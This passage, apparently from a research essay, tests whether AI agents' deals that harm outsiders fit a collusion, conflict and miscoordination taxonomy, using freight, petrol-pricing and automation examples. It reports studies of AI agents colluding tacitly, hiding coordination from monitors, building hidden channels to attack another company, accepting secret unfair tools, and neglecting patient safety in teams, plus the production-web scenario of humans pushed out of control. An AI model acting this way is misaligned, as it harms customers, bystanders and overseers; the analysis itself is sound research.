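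Honest pairs would match in one round out of six, or about 17%. The actual pairs reported a match in about 82% of rounds, and people who rolled and reported both numbers by themselves did so in about 55%. People lied for their own gain, but considerably more when a partner gained as well. The money came from the researchers, who had set the rules and could afford the loss. Someone who would cheat researchers to help a partner might hesitate to cheat a family with little money for food.

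Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) studied whether people who make sacrifices for their group want to help it or to hurt its rivals. In *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, each member of two groups received some money to keep or give to either of two funds. One fund helped the giver's own group. The other helped it just as much and also took money from the rival group.

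People gave almost entirely to the harmless fund. When members of a group could talk beforehand, they gave more to help one another but no more to hurt the other side. In another version of the game, the harmful fund was the only one, and people still contributed to it. Outsiders could therefore be hurt without hostility when helping the group also meant hurting them.

The freight case falls between these two versions, because the companies could choose light traffic but would earn slightly less. In Halevy and colleagues' game, sparing the other group cost the givers' own group nothing, so we can't infer from it how many people would give up a small gain to spare strangers a much larger loss, let alone how many AI agents would.

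The negotiation experiments with AI agents don't answer this either, because the sales in them had no measured effect on anyone but the buyer and seller. Studies of pricing algorithms come closer, since customers pay more when the sellers succeed, but rival sellers are supposed to compete. No experiment seems to have had agents openly negotiate a legitimate deal that harms someone without an agent by a known amount when a less harmful deal is available. Such an experiment would also need to establish whether the agents knew about the harm, because an agent that chooses heavy traffic without knowing about the residents has a different fault from one that knows and chooses it anyway.

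### From one bargain to a whole economy

No experiment has tested whether many such deals could gradually push people out of an economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify economies of agents by whether they emerged by themselves or were designed, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. These distinctions help show how far existing experiments are from testing that gradual exclusion. Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to emerge by itself, on a vast scale, with few barriers between it and the human economy, and warn that this could bring systemic economic risk and greater inequality.

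*Project Deal* was almost the opposite of the production web. Anthropic designed it, it lasted a week, and little left the experiment except some bicycles, books and ping-pong balls. Everyone had $100 and an agent, and nobody's salary depended on the result. A closer experiment would have to let people's losses affect what they could do next.

The experiments have measured some advantages that might accumulate, such as a few dollars on a second-hand item or a preference for AI-written descriptions, but not whether they would. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and a better agent lets one grow its capital by 6% a year while the other grows by 5%. After 70 years, the first would be almost twice as large. But its rival could probably buy the same agent within a few months. The experiments didn't let people switch to a better model during a market, even after a bad deal, so they don't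 show whether such a lead would be likely to last.

No one in these experiments voted, went on strike, retrained or persuaded a government to step in, and any of these could slow or reverse the process. A simulated economy could run through decades in an afternoon, but its designers would have to decide beforehand how quickly companies drop human suppliers and how strongly the public reacts. Critch, Kulveit and their critics disagree on both points.

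## Is it collusion under another name?

Price-fixing resembles the freight and supermarket deals because in each case the parties cooperate successfully and someone else loses. If these deals are collusion, they already fit the three-way classification. But writers on AI define collusion in several ways, and only some of their definitions cover the deals. Pricing software, the standard example of AI collusion, is a useful comparison for the freight deal.

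### How sellers can collude without speaking

Suppose two petrol stations share a market of 1,000 litres a day. Each can set a high price, which earns 10 cents a litre, or a low price, which earns 6 cents. At equal prices they split the customers, and otherwise the cheaper station gets them all. Each station earns $50 a day if both set the high price and $30 if both set the low price. A station that undercuts a high-priced rival earns $60, while the rival earns nothing.

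If the stations met only once, each would do best with the low price, whatever the other did. But they meet every day. Suppose each keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, and then charges the low price for good. Undercutting would bring in an extra $10 on the first day and cost $20 on every day after that. Let δ be what a dollar tomorrow is worth to a station compared with a dollar today. Keeping the price high pays if

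50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 30δ / (1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least 1/3. A dollar tomorrow is worth almost a full dollar today, so both stations keep their prices high. Their customers pay $40 a day more than they would at the low price, although the stations have never exchanged a word. Economists call this tacit collusion. In explicit collusion the sellers communicate, for example at secret meetings.

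According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, collusion is easiest where a few sellers compete repeatedly, can see what the others do, and face little threat from newcomers. They also need a way to catch and punish anyone who cheats. Software is good at this, because a seller gains almost nothing by undercutting a rival that can match the price cut within minutes.

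Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested whether software would find such a strategy by itself. They simulated a standard pricing game in which a separate Q-learning program set each seller's price. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much it will earn in the long run by charging price a in situation s, where the situation might be yesterday's prices. After each round it adjusts the estimate:

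Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how fast the program learns, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate of what it can earn from then on. The program tries different prices and gradually settles on those with the highest estimates. Nobody had programmed the sellers to collude, and they couldn't message each other, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price.

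*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites evidence that such programs, once trained, retaliate when one of them cuts its price, much as the petrol stations do in the example. This matters because high prices alone might only mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. In Assad and colleagues' study, the 28% rise in margins occurred where two competing stations had both adopted pricing software. Where only one had, margins did not change, as we would expect if the extra profit came from two programs reacting to each other. The researchers had to use sudden changes in a station's pricing to infer when it had adopted the software, so they may have misjudged some stations.

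Sellers run by language models behave in a similar way. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Fish and colleagues (2024) found such sellers settling on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that merely forbidding collusion did not prevent it when agents were under strong pressure to perform. Other researchers have seen language models divide a market between them or coordinate as sellers in an auction. Keppo and colleagues (2025) found less collusion among language models when there were more of them and when their algorithms differed.

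Agents that collude may also leave few traces. Rose and colleagues examined a simulation in which agents colluded without being told to, and the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. All this evidence on language models comes from simulated markets. The German software was simpler, but it set prices that real drivers paid.

### What the freight deal lacks

In each of these studies, the researchers could name the outcome that people wanted and measure how far the sellers had moved from it. Petrol stations ought to compete for customers. In the example, each station would make $30 a day if they competed, so the other $20 comes from not competing.

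*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* includes this comparison in its definition of collusion. Under it, sellers collude if they keep their profits above what they would earn in a one-off encounter, sustain those profits by punishing anyone who departs from the arrangement, and leave a third party worse off than the one-off outcome would. The petrol stations meet all three conditions.

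The freight company and the warehouse have no competition to abandon. They would sign the heavy-traffic contract even if they never expected to meet again, because no other deal is better for either of them. They also don't need threats to sustain the contract, since a company that walked out would lose its own $7,000 or $5,000 a month.

In the model of AI layoffs, members of the pact to automate less are tempted to cheat, as they would be in a cartel. The freight deal creates no such temptation, but it has a victim and the pact does not.

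The production web has plenty of competition, which is part of the problem. An investigator who looked for rising margins there, as in the German study, would probably conclude that the market was healthy.

### What different definitions require

Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why AI collusion may not fit that definition. It is hard to say whether simple trading software intends anything, and existing laws may not apply to what such software does. Explicit and tacit collusion may also be harder to tell apart when agents communicate differently from people.

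Secrecy is an unreliable sign of collusion even among people. The European Commission found that container shipping companies signalled future price rises to one another through public announcements. Conversely, two companies may keep a joint invention secret until they patent it, without harming anyone.

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) also defines collusion without requiring secrecy. It starts from a common view that collusion consists of a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. It keeps only the last part, because the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the agents hide their cooperation or intend it.

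Their definition compares two joint policies, where a joint policy is a full description of how every agent behaves. Policy π′ is weakly collusive relative to policy π if

Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j, and Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i

where U is the total payoff an agent can expect over time. There must be at least two colluders and one victim, and nobody can be both. In strong collusion, π and π′ must also be Nash equilibria, where no agent gains by changing course alone.

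Whether a contract is collusive depends on the alternative it is compared with. If we count the residents as players, both freight deals are weakly collusive compared with no deal, because the companies gain and the residents lose 3 from light traffic or 15 from heavy traffic. But the light deal is not collusive compared with the heavy one, because it leaves the residents 12 better off and the companies slightly worse off.

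The strong form can include ordinary contracts. Suppose each company proposes no deal, light traffic or heavy traffic, and they sign a contract only if their proposals match. If both propose heavy traffic, a company that changes its proposal loses the contract, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. No deal is also an equilibrium, because one company can't create a contract alone. The heavy-traffic deal is therefore strongly collusive relative to no deal, even though the companies have only agreed on terms.

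In the production web, whether a person is a victim depends on how much later years count. Suppose a person gains 10 a year from cheap goods for 30 years and then loses 20 every year after that. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, the total is a gain of about 71, and the person is not a victim. If each year counts 2% less, the total is a loss of about 318, and the person is.

Rose and colleagues object that language models may not have consistent preferences, so it may be impossible to say whether an agent is better off. This matters less in the freight case, where the payoffs are the companies' money. They also think Foxabbott and colleagues leave out communication, and that agents who don't communicate are only coordinating or cooperating. Rose and colleagues define a group as colluding if its members communicate and then take actions that an outside party, such as the platform's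 operator, considers harmful. Watching what others did earlier counts as communication, so petrol stations that react to each other's prices can be colluding.

Their definition also covers harm to someone who was never part of the system. Their example is a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, confined to closed test environments, built hidden channels between themselves and coordinated attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of the agents lost anything, but Rose and colleagues think the harm to Hugging Face is what mattered. The residents are outsiders in the same sense, but a contract for deliveries is normally welcome, whereas nobody disputes that breaking into a company's systems is harmful.

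*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines collusion more narrowly, as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended and benefits the agents at others' expense. The definition is meant for groups of agents that spread false news or post fake reviews on a shopping site. The freight companies hid nothing and broke no rule. An economy that develops on its own also has no designer whose rules its agents could break.

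Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, propose a definition for teams of agents that share an assigned goal. A subgroup colludes if its actions reduce the team's performance by at least some chosen amount Δ:

Fₙ(x*) − Fₙ(x) ≥ Δ

Here Fₙ measures performance on the assigned goal, x* is the best outcome for that goal, and x is the outcome when the subgroup follows a different plan. Since nobody can guarantee the best outcome in practice, Nakamura and colleagues instead use what the team achieves when it works normally. An honest mistake could reduce performance too, so they also have a language model read the agents' messages for signs of collusion.

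Suppose the two freight agents' assigned goal is their companies' combined profit. Heavy traffic earns 12, the highest available, so the loss is zero and there is no collusion. If the agents chose light traffic to spare the residents, profit would fall by 2, and the formula would count that as collusion for any Δ up to 2. If the assigned goal is instead the welfare of everyone affected, light traffic scores 7 and heavy traffic −3. Light traffic then has no loss, and heavy traffic has a loss of 10, which counts as collusion for any Δ up to 10.

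Competition law uses a different test. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Two petrol stations that only watch and match each other's prices generally break neither law, because they haven't agreed on anything. The freight contract is an agreement, but it doesn't restrict competition.

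The supermarket's contracts might break competition law. If the chain signed every farm in the area to exclusive contracts for years, rival shops would have nobody to buy from, and competition authorities examine contracts that shut rivals out. An agreement between rivals to automate more slowly might also break the law, even if it helped workers.

The table applies each definition to the petrol stations, the two freight deals and the main version of the production web.

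| Definition | Petrol stations that match high prices | Heavy traffic | Light traffic | Production web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual sense: secretive cooperation at others' expense | Doubtful, since the prices are public | No | No | No |
| Hammond and colleagues: unwanted cooperation | Yes | Yes, if the residents' wishes decide | Yes, if the residents' wishes decide | Not at first, but yes once people object |
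| Foxabbott and colleagues, weak form: the parties gain and a victim loses | Yes, relative to low prices | Yes, relative to no deal | Yes relative to no deal, no relative to heavy traffic | Depends on how much later years count |
| Rose and colleagues: communication and actions that an outside party counts as harmful | Yes, if a regulator objects | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges |
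| Ren and colleagues: secret departure from a designer's rules | Only if hidden and against the rules | No | No | No |
| Nakamura and colleagues: loss to the assigned goal | No if the goal is profit, yes if it is low prices | No if the goal is profit, yes if it is everyone's welfare | Yes if the goal is profit, no if it is everyone's welfare | No if the goal is production, yes if it is people's welfare |
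| *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*: threats hold profits above the one-off level and a third party loses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Competition law: an agreement that restricts competition | Usually not | Probably not | Probably not | Hard to prove |

### The argument for a broad definition

The residents lose the same amount of sleep whether the companies sign their contract in public or in secret, and whether or not a rule forbids it. If collusion required secrecy or a broken rule, a harmful arrangement might not count as collusion just because nobody had yet thought to prohibit it.

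Most definitions of collusion assume parties who would normally compete. Hammond and colleagues also include agents with complementary interests when some kinds of cooperation between them are undesirable, and call such agents "jointly misaligned". A freight company and a warehouse have complementary interests, so this part of the definition fits them better than the usual market examples do.

Collusion can harm people as workers as well as customers. In 2025 the European Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million for taking part in a cartel. Among other things, they had agreed not to poach each other's employees, which deprived those employees of better offers. An economy in which automated firms have stopped hiring people might look like a larger version of the same offence.

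The resemblance is limited, though. Delivery Hero and Glovo should have competed for staff but agreed not to. In the production web, each firm replaces its workers because machines are faster, and would do so without any agreement. The firms' trade with each other then makes the replacement more profitable. Anyone who called that trade collusion would have to explain why people didn't want it, even though it supplied them with cheap goods for years.

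### Unwanted by whom, and compared with what?

Someone has to decide which cooperation is unwanted. The freight company and the warehouse want their contract, but most of the residents don't. A resident who works at the warehouse may be glad of the business and still hate the noise. People can also object to one instance of a kind of cooperation they generally want. Almost everyone wants transport companies to make contracts with warehouses, even if they don't want this one.

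If making one outsider worse off were enough for collusion, nearly every trade would count. Suppose a bakery switches to a mill with cheaper flour. The bakery and the new mill gain, and the old mill loses a customer. This is how competition is meant to work, but it is weak collusion under Foxabbott and colleagues' definition if last year is the baseline.

We could narrow the definition by counting only deals that leave people worse off in total. The heavy-traffic case would then count as collusion, because it lowers the total by 3, but the light-traffic case would not. However, this test wouldn't count the harm to the self-employed drivers in the earlier example, who lose 15 while other businesses gain 15. Most people who lose work to AI might be in the same position as those drivers. We could instead count only deals that break a rule or violate a right. That test would be easier to apply,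 but it would also miss harms that no rule yet covers.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the test. Suppose a manager in the production web used to live on $50,000 a year. After losing the job, the manager has a pension that, because prices are low, buys as much as $60,000 used to. The manager is $10,000 better off than before. But if the firms had shared more of their gains, the manager might have had $90,000, which is $30,000 more than the pension provides.

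Researchers can avoid this difficulty in experiments because they choose the comparison themselves. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had language models play games in groups of four. In some games, two players could use a secret tool, such as a private message channel. Games without the tool served as the baseline. The pair had weakly colluded if they scored higher than in the baseline and the other players scored lower. Zeng and Rudzicz did not test for strong collusion, because language models need not play equilibrium strategies and checking would have required a separate analysis.

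Nobody can rerun an economy without its automated firms to see who would have been better off. The German researchers came closest to this for petrol, by comparing stations that had adopted the software with stations that hadn't. If a production web spread to nearly every industry, few unaffected firms or people would be left to compare with.

### The boundary problem

Regulators and engineers who want to stop collusion among AI agents have to tell harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, by Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, calls this the boundary problem. A monitor that is too lax misses real harm, while one that is too strict punishes agents for useful teamwork and may make them so cautious that they stop cooperating at all.

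Agents can act alike without coordinating if they share training data or a design, or are reacting to the same events. For example, the fifty copies of one model that crowded onto the same road had no contact with each other and were making themselves late. A monitor that looked only for similar behaviour might have flagged them for collusion.

Idowu and colleagues doubt that one threshold could work in every field. They suggest that each field may need its own baseline for how agents behave when they compete properly. Economists can estimate such a baseline for petrol from costs and the number of sellers. In new uses of AI, perhaps nobody yet knows what proper competition looks like.

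The freight case raises a harder version of the problem. Idowu and colleagues are mainly concerned with agents that ought to compete, where better data could eventually reveal the right baseline. With more data about the freight company and the warehouse, we could learn how loud the trucks are and how much the residents mind, but people would still have to decide how much noise the companies have a right to make.

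Agents can't be relied on to notice the boundary by themselves. When Zeng and Rudzicz described their secret tools as unfair to the other players, ten of twelve models accepted them at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when the description was neutral and didn't mention the unfairness, Claude accepted the private channel every time and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted the channel in 6% of trials when the offer called it unfair and in every trial when it didn't. These models' refusals depended heavily on being told that the tool was unfair, and a delivery contract doesn't come with that warning.

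A public decision made beforehand would supply the baseline that the freight deal lacks. Suppose the town had limited the street to light traffic, and the agents arranged for heavy traffic anyway. The residents would be 12 worse off than the town had decided they should be. Hammond and colleagues' definition would then clearly cover the contract, and so would Ren and colleagues' if the agents had hidden it. The contract and the noise would be unchanged, but someone with authority would have said which cooperation was unwanted. In the production web, people reach that judgement only when the factories are too well defended to shut down.

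## Does it become conflict or miscoordination once people are counted?

To call the freight deal collusion, we have to decide which cooperation is unwanted. The test for conflict also requires a decision, about whom to count. An outcome meets that test if it is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that someone could do better without anyone else doing worse. Whether the freight deal meets it depends on whether we count the residents.

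### Counting the residents

If only the freight company and the warehouse count, the heavy-traffic deal is on the frontier, because it gives them (7, 5) and no other available deal gives either of them more. The light-traffic deal is off the frontier, because both companies earn less from it. If the agents had chosen light traffic to spare the residents, that choice would therefore count as conflict.

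Now suppose the residents count too, and the parties can pay each other. Heavy traffic gives payoffs of (7, 5, −15). If the companies switch to light traffic and the residents pay each of them 1, the payoffs become (7, 5, −5). The companies lose nothing and the residents are 10 better off, so the heavy-traffic deal is off the frontier and is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it.

If the residents can't pay, the heavy deal is back on the frontier. The companies like heavy traffic best and no deal least, and the residents rank the three outcomes in the opposite order, so any change that helps one side hurts the other.

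| Who counts | No deal | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two companies | Off the frontier | Off the frontier | On the frontier |
| Companies and residents, no payments | On the frontier | On the frontier | On the frontier |
| Companies and residents, with payments | Off the frontier | On the frontier | Off the frontier |

Without payments, a harmful deal is less likely to fail the test when more people count. Each person we add is one more whom a change might hurt, so more outcomes end up on the frontier. The heavy deal fails only if the residents can offer $2,000 a month, or about $1.67 from each of the 1,200 households. If they could raise only $1,900, the deal would be efficient again, though the trucks would be just as loud. Whether the same contract counts as conflict could therefore depend on how much money the residents have.

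Adding up everyone's payoffs avoids this problem. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, measure how far the average payoff falls short of the best available average. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the motorway, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3, giving (3, 3). Sending one car to the beach road would give (6, 2), which is worse for that car, so (3, 3) is on the frontier if the cars can't pay each other. But the average would rise from 3 to 4, and Sourbut and colleagues treat the congestion as a failure to cooperate. By this measure, heavy traffic counts as a failure to cooperate whether or not the residents can pay, because the total payoff is −3, compared with 7 under light traffic.

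### Harm without waste

Light traffic has the highest total of the three outcomes and is on the frontier whenever the residents count, but the residents still lose 3. The companies could compensate them in full, which might give (4.5, 2.5, 0). That outcome is also on the frontier, so neither the Pareto test nor the total gives us a reason to prefer light traffic with compensation to light traffic without it, or the reverse.

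Similarly, restoring the self-employed drivers' income would require other businesses to give up their gain. Conflict therefore includes harm only if it is wasteful, meaning that a better deal for everyone was available. It excludes efficient harm, where somebody would have to give something up.

This may be reasonable for $3,000 worth of noise. Towns settle such matters through politics, and few people would call it a failure of the agents. But the frontier also includes much worse outcomes, such as one in Coles and Hammond's farming economy that is efficient with everyone counted, yet fifty people starve.

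Totals and averages can hide such losses even when researchers measure everyone. After their traffic experiment, Ezaki and colleagues recommended reporting costs separately for each type of participant, alongside the group average.

### A conflict among the owners

People can also be in conflict over whether to use agents at all. Sourbut and colleagues distinguish the agents' game from their principals' game, which has the same actions but counts the principals' payoffs. They prove that the outcome is on the principals' frontier if the agents are fully capable, individually and together, and each agent's goals exactly match its principal's.

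The freight deal meets these conditions, so it counts as a success in this model. The residents can't appear because the model pairs every principal with one agent. Lewis Hammond, lead author of the three-way classification, also co-wrote this paper, and he and his co-authors suggest dropping the one-to-one pairing in future work.

Suppose two companies each earn 3 with people in charge, and each owner must decide whether to automate fully. Automating saves a company 3. But its former workers then spend 4 less, so each company loses 2 in sales. An owner who automates alone gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and the other gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both automate, each gets 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

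| | Second owner keeps people in charge | Second owner automates |
|---|---|---|
| First owner keeps people in charge | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| First owner automates | (4, 1) | (2, 2) |

Each owner does better by automating, whatever the other does. Both therefore automate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither did. The outcome is off the owners' Pareto frontier even without payments between them, so the owners are in conflict.

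Meanwhile, the owners' agents may be trading well with each other. The payoffs of 2 assume that they are, and the owners would get even less if the agents missed good deals. The agents can succeed completely at their task while the owners regret having given it to them. The proof about capable agents doesn't rule this out, because it would apply to the owners' decision only if the agents could also arrange a binding promise not to automate.

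The numbers fit a simple case of the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, in which automation has no adjustment costs. They show that this case is a prisoner's dilemma when each automated job destroys more spending than it saves the firm in costs and there are enough firms to share the lost sales. Talking doesn't solve the dilemma, for the same reason that a pact to automate less is unlikely to last.

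We can therefore read the competitive pressure in the production web as conflict. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch offers two explanations of how the story ends. One is that many agents together destroyed humanity, with none mainly responsible. The other is that pressure to produce gradually excluded people from control. Critch considers the two compatible, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but the first suggests giving agents strong preferences against pushing people aside, while the second suggests reducing the pressure.

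The owners' game helps explain why the pressure continues even when no owner wants the result. In the discussion under the post, Critch agreed that this was a bargaining failure. The companies in the story bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as production, but not over harder ones, such as protecting human values.

The countries in the story that relax their rules to keep up with others are in the same position. Hammond and colleagues count a race to the bottom on legislation as conflict.

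### People outside the owners' game

The owners' game leaves out people who own nothing. Workers appear in it only as customers whose spending the companies will lose. If the owners agreed to keep people in charge, the workers would benefit, but only because the owners wanted their spending.

Suppose AI becomes cheaper, so that automating saves a company 5 instead of 3. If both owners automate, each now gets 3 + 5 − 4 = 4, which is more than they earned with people in charge. The outcome is on the owners' frontier and they are no longer in conflict, but the workers lose just as much as before.

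Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's fuller model includes workers' incomes. The table shows its results for the earlier example, in which seven competing firms automate 65% of their tasks instead of the more profitable 35%. The amounts are per $100 that a firm originally paid in wages. Displaced workers replace 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits.

| Tasks automated | Change in the firm's profit | Workers' income |
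|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100.00 |
| 17.5% | +$4.60 | $87.80 |
| 35% | +$6.10 | $75.50 |
| 65% | +$1.60 | $54.50 |

Cutting automation from 65% to 35% would help both owners and workers, so stopping at 65% is conflict whether or not the workers are counted. At 35%, the workers still have $24.50 less than they started with, but any further cut would reduce the owners' profits. That puts 35% on the frontier, unless the workers can pay the owners to cut further.

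Anyone who wants less than 35% automation must value workers' incomes for their own sake. A planner who gave those incomes a fifth of the weight, and profits the rest, would choose 17.5%. If workers' incomes got a third of the weight, the planner would allow no automation. Competition among the owners therefore accounts for 30 percentage points of the gap between 65% and 17.5%, and concern for the workers accounts for the other 17.5.

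These figures are amounts of money, so they leave out anything workers gain from lower prices. They also can't show how much weight workers should have.

### When agents share one objective

Miscoordination requires agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, which is rare among people. Hammond and colleagues give the example of teammates who both want to win a match but may each want to score the winning point.

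The freight and warehouse agents' case is fairly close to miscoordination, since both agents rank heavy traffic first and no deal last. But they got the outcome they both liked best, so they didn't fail to coordinate. Counting the residents moves the case further from miscoordination, because their preferences are the reverse of the companies'.

Hammond and colleagues think identical objectives are most likely when one principal uses several agents. Suppose the town is that principal. It owns both the trucks and the warehouse, and tells its agents to maximize the total payoff, including the residents' share. If each agent assumes the other has checked the noise, they may arrange heavy traffic and end up with −3 instead of 7. This would be miscoordination, and the residents would suffer most.

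In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that comes close to this. They asked AI agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the scenario, a missed case is fatal. Single agents built some of the programs, and teams of one manager and eight programmers built the others. All the agents in a team ran on the same model and had the same goals.

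With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs missed on average 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases in the test set of 100 patients than the single agent's did. That is a gap of about 59 percentage points in the share of cases caught. For the two least capable models, the gap was about 1 and 5 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as another agent's job. Putting one agent in charge of safety and giving the whole team a written safety specification brought the results back to the single agent's level.

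It is less clear that the teams fell short of their goal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible because treating 27 of the patients with sepsis at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 on average. The teams' programs missed more cases than the single agent's but cost less. Srinivasan and colleagues judge the teams against the single agent's choice, but a manager who cared mainly about the budget might prefer the teams'. The result is miscoordination only if the shared objective gives patients' lives about as much weight as the single agent did.

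Agents with different principals can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the differences between those principals. In another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

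The agent that placed the order or booking had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of runs it acted before seeing the request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and made agents read their messages first, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases unchanged. The users wanted different things, so these failures would formally count as conflict, but many look more like poor communication.

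### Does the label depend only on who counts?

On one view, an outcome seems to fall outside the classification only because we have left someone out. The owners' game supports this. A single owner of both companies would compare totals of 6, 5 and 4 and keep people in charge. If that owner's agents automated both companies anyway, they would have failed at a shared objective. The outcome (2, 2) is therefore conflict with two owners and miscoordination with one. Similarly, the heavy-traffic deal is a success for the companies but becomes conflict once we count residents who can pay.

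Critch's post quotes a similar example from AI Impacts, a research group, in which Bob uses an AI system whose values differ from his. Bob gets a great business and the AI gets the future. Both do well by their own standards, but the rest of the world is worse off. If we count only Bob and the AI, their cooperation has succeeded. Critch, too, thought the problem was closer to a failure to cooperate on alignment, and denied that cooperation itself was to blame.

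This view works well for wasteful harm but fails for efficient harm, because the light-traffic deal stays on the frontier even when every resident is counted.

Counting AI systems as players can make a catastrophe Pareto efficient. Suppose the systems in the production web want only to produce. Keeping people alive would use land and energy that could go into production, so an outcome in which all people have died could be Pareto efficient. If we count only people, that outcome is clearly inefficient. We can't use the Pareto test to decide who counts, because we have to decide that before we can apply it.

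Calling the harm "conflict" also suggests that the parties failed to reach a deal. That description is helpful for heavy traffic, because a deal with the residents would have left nobody worse off. Giving the residents a capable agent might then be enough, if they had the money to pay. For light traffic, even perfect bargaining wouldn't help residents who had no right to refuse, because stopping the remaining trucks would cost the companies more than it is worth to the residents.

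## Is a further category needed?

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by comparing what people wanted from the agents with what the agents did. They list a failure in two of the four possible combinations.

| | Agents cooperate | Agents don't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| People want cooperation | No failure listed | Miscoordination or conflict |
| People want competition | Collusion | No failure listed |

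The light-traffic deal belongs in the top left box. People want freight companies and warehouses to make contracts, and the two agents made one that suited both companies. But the residents lost 3, and the classification has no name for that loss.

People can lose in the bottom right box too. When a new bakery undercuts an old one, the two bakeries compete as people want them to, and the old baker may be ruined. Hardly anyone would call that a failure, so somebody losing isn't enough to justify a new category.

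In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues named both collusion and exclusion in a section heading. In 2025, Hammond and colleagues presented undesirable cooperation as a topic that earlier research agendas had left out. They equated it with collusion and gave exclusion no heading.

Parts of the idea do appear elsewhere in their work. Their list of ethical implications includes "agentic inequality", the gap between people with strong agents and people with weak ones or none. In discussing conflict, they warn that companies' agents could leave only a few powerful actors with access to roads, communication networks and natural resources.

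Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, think a classification of AI harms is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful ways to intervene. As an example of a useless one, they imagine sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month. This would cover every harm without helping anyone understand them.

### The case for leaving the classification alone

Hammond and colleagues may have left this kind of harm out on purpose. They contrast their work with the catastrophes that Critch and Russell describe, and say they want more concrete examples on a more modest scale. That would explain why the production web is missing, but not why they include nothing like the freight deal, which is very modest in scale.

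Their rule excluding risks that a single AI system could pose may also apply, because this harm doesn't seem to require two agents. If the freight company bought the warehouse and put one agent in charge of both, that agent would choose heavy traffic and earn the same 12, and the residents would lose the same 15.

But this argument would also remove collusion from the classification. One agent that ran both petrol stations would charge the high price, and drivers would pay the same extra $40 a day. The argument also doesn't apply to the production web, because competition between firms drives it. A single owner of all the firms could slow down without losing business to a rival.

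Perhaps the risk factors already cover what a new category would. Selection pressures determine which traits spread among AI systems, and they include companies' choices about which systems to adopt or drop. In the production web, firms keep the fastest agents, so agents that stop to consult people gradually disappear. Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has, as when termites build a mound that no single termite could plan. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents might come to rely on one another so much that the group acts to preserve itself. This resembles the later stages of the production web, although they call the idea speculative and know of no example among advanced AI agents.

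Several of their case studies illustrate only risk factors, so they could include the production web on the same basis. The freight deal would still not fit, because it involved two agents and one contract and did not depend on anything evolving or emerging.

One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own. On that view, we should list lost jobs and lost sleep as the harms and mention the agents only as a cause. This works for counting harms, but it is less helpful to someone who has to test a group of agents before any harm has occurred.

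A broad reading of collusion might also cover such cases. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) summarises collusion in the three-way classification as agents cooperating in ways undesirable to humans. The heavy-traffic deal would qualify, but so would nearly every trade, and investigators could no longer use the term to work out what to look for.

Another objection is that the agents in these cases aren't at fault, because they did what their principals asked. If the town has never limited traffic on the street, or the tax system shares out the gains from AI badly, the failure lies in law and politics and doesn't belong on a list of agent failures.

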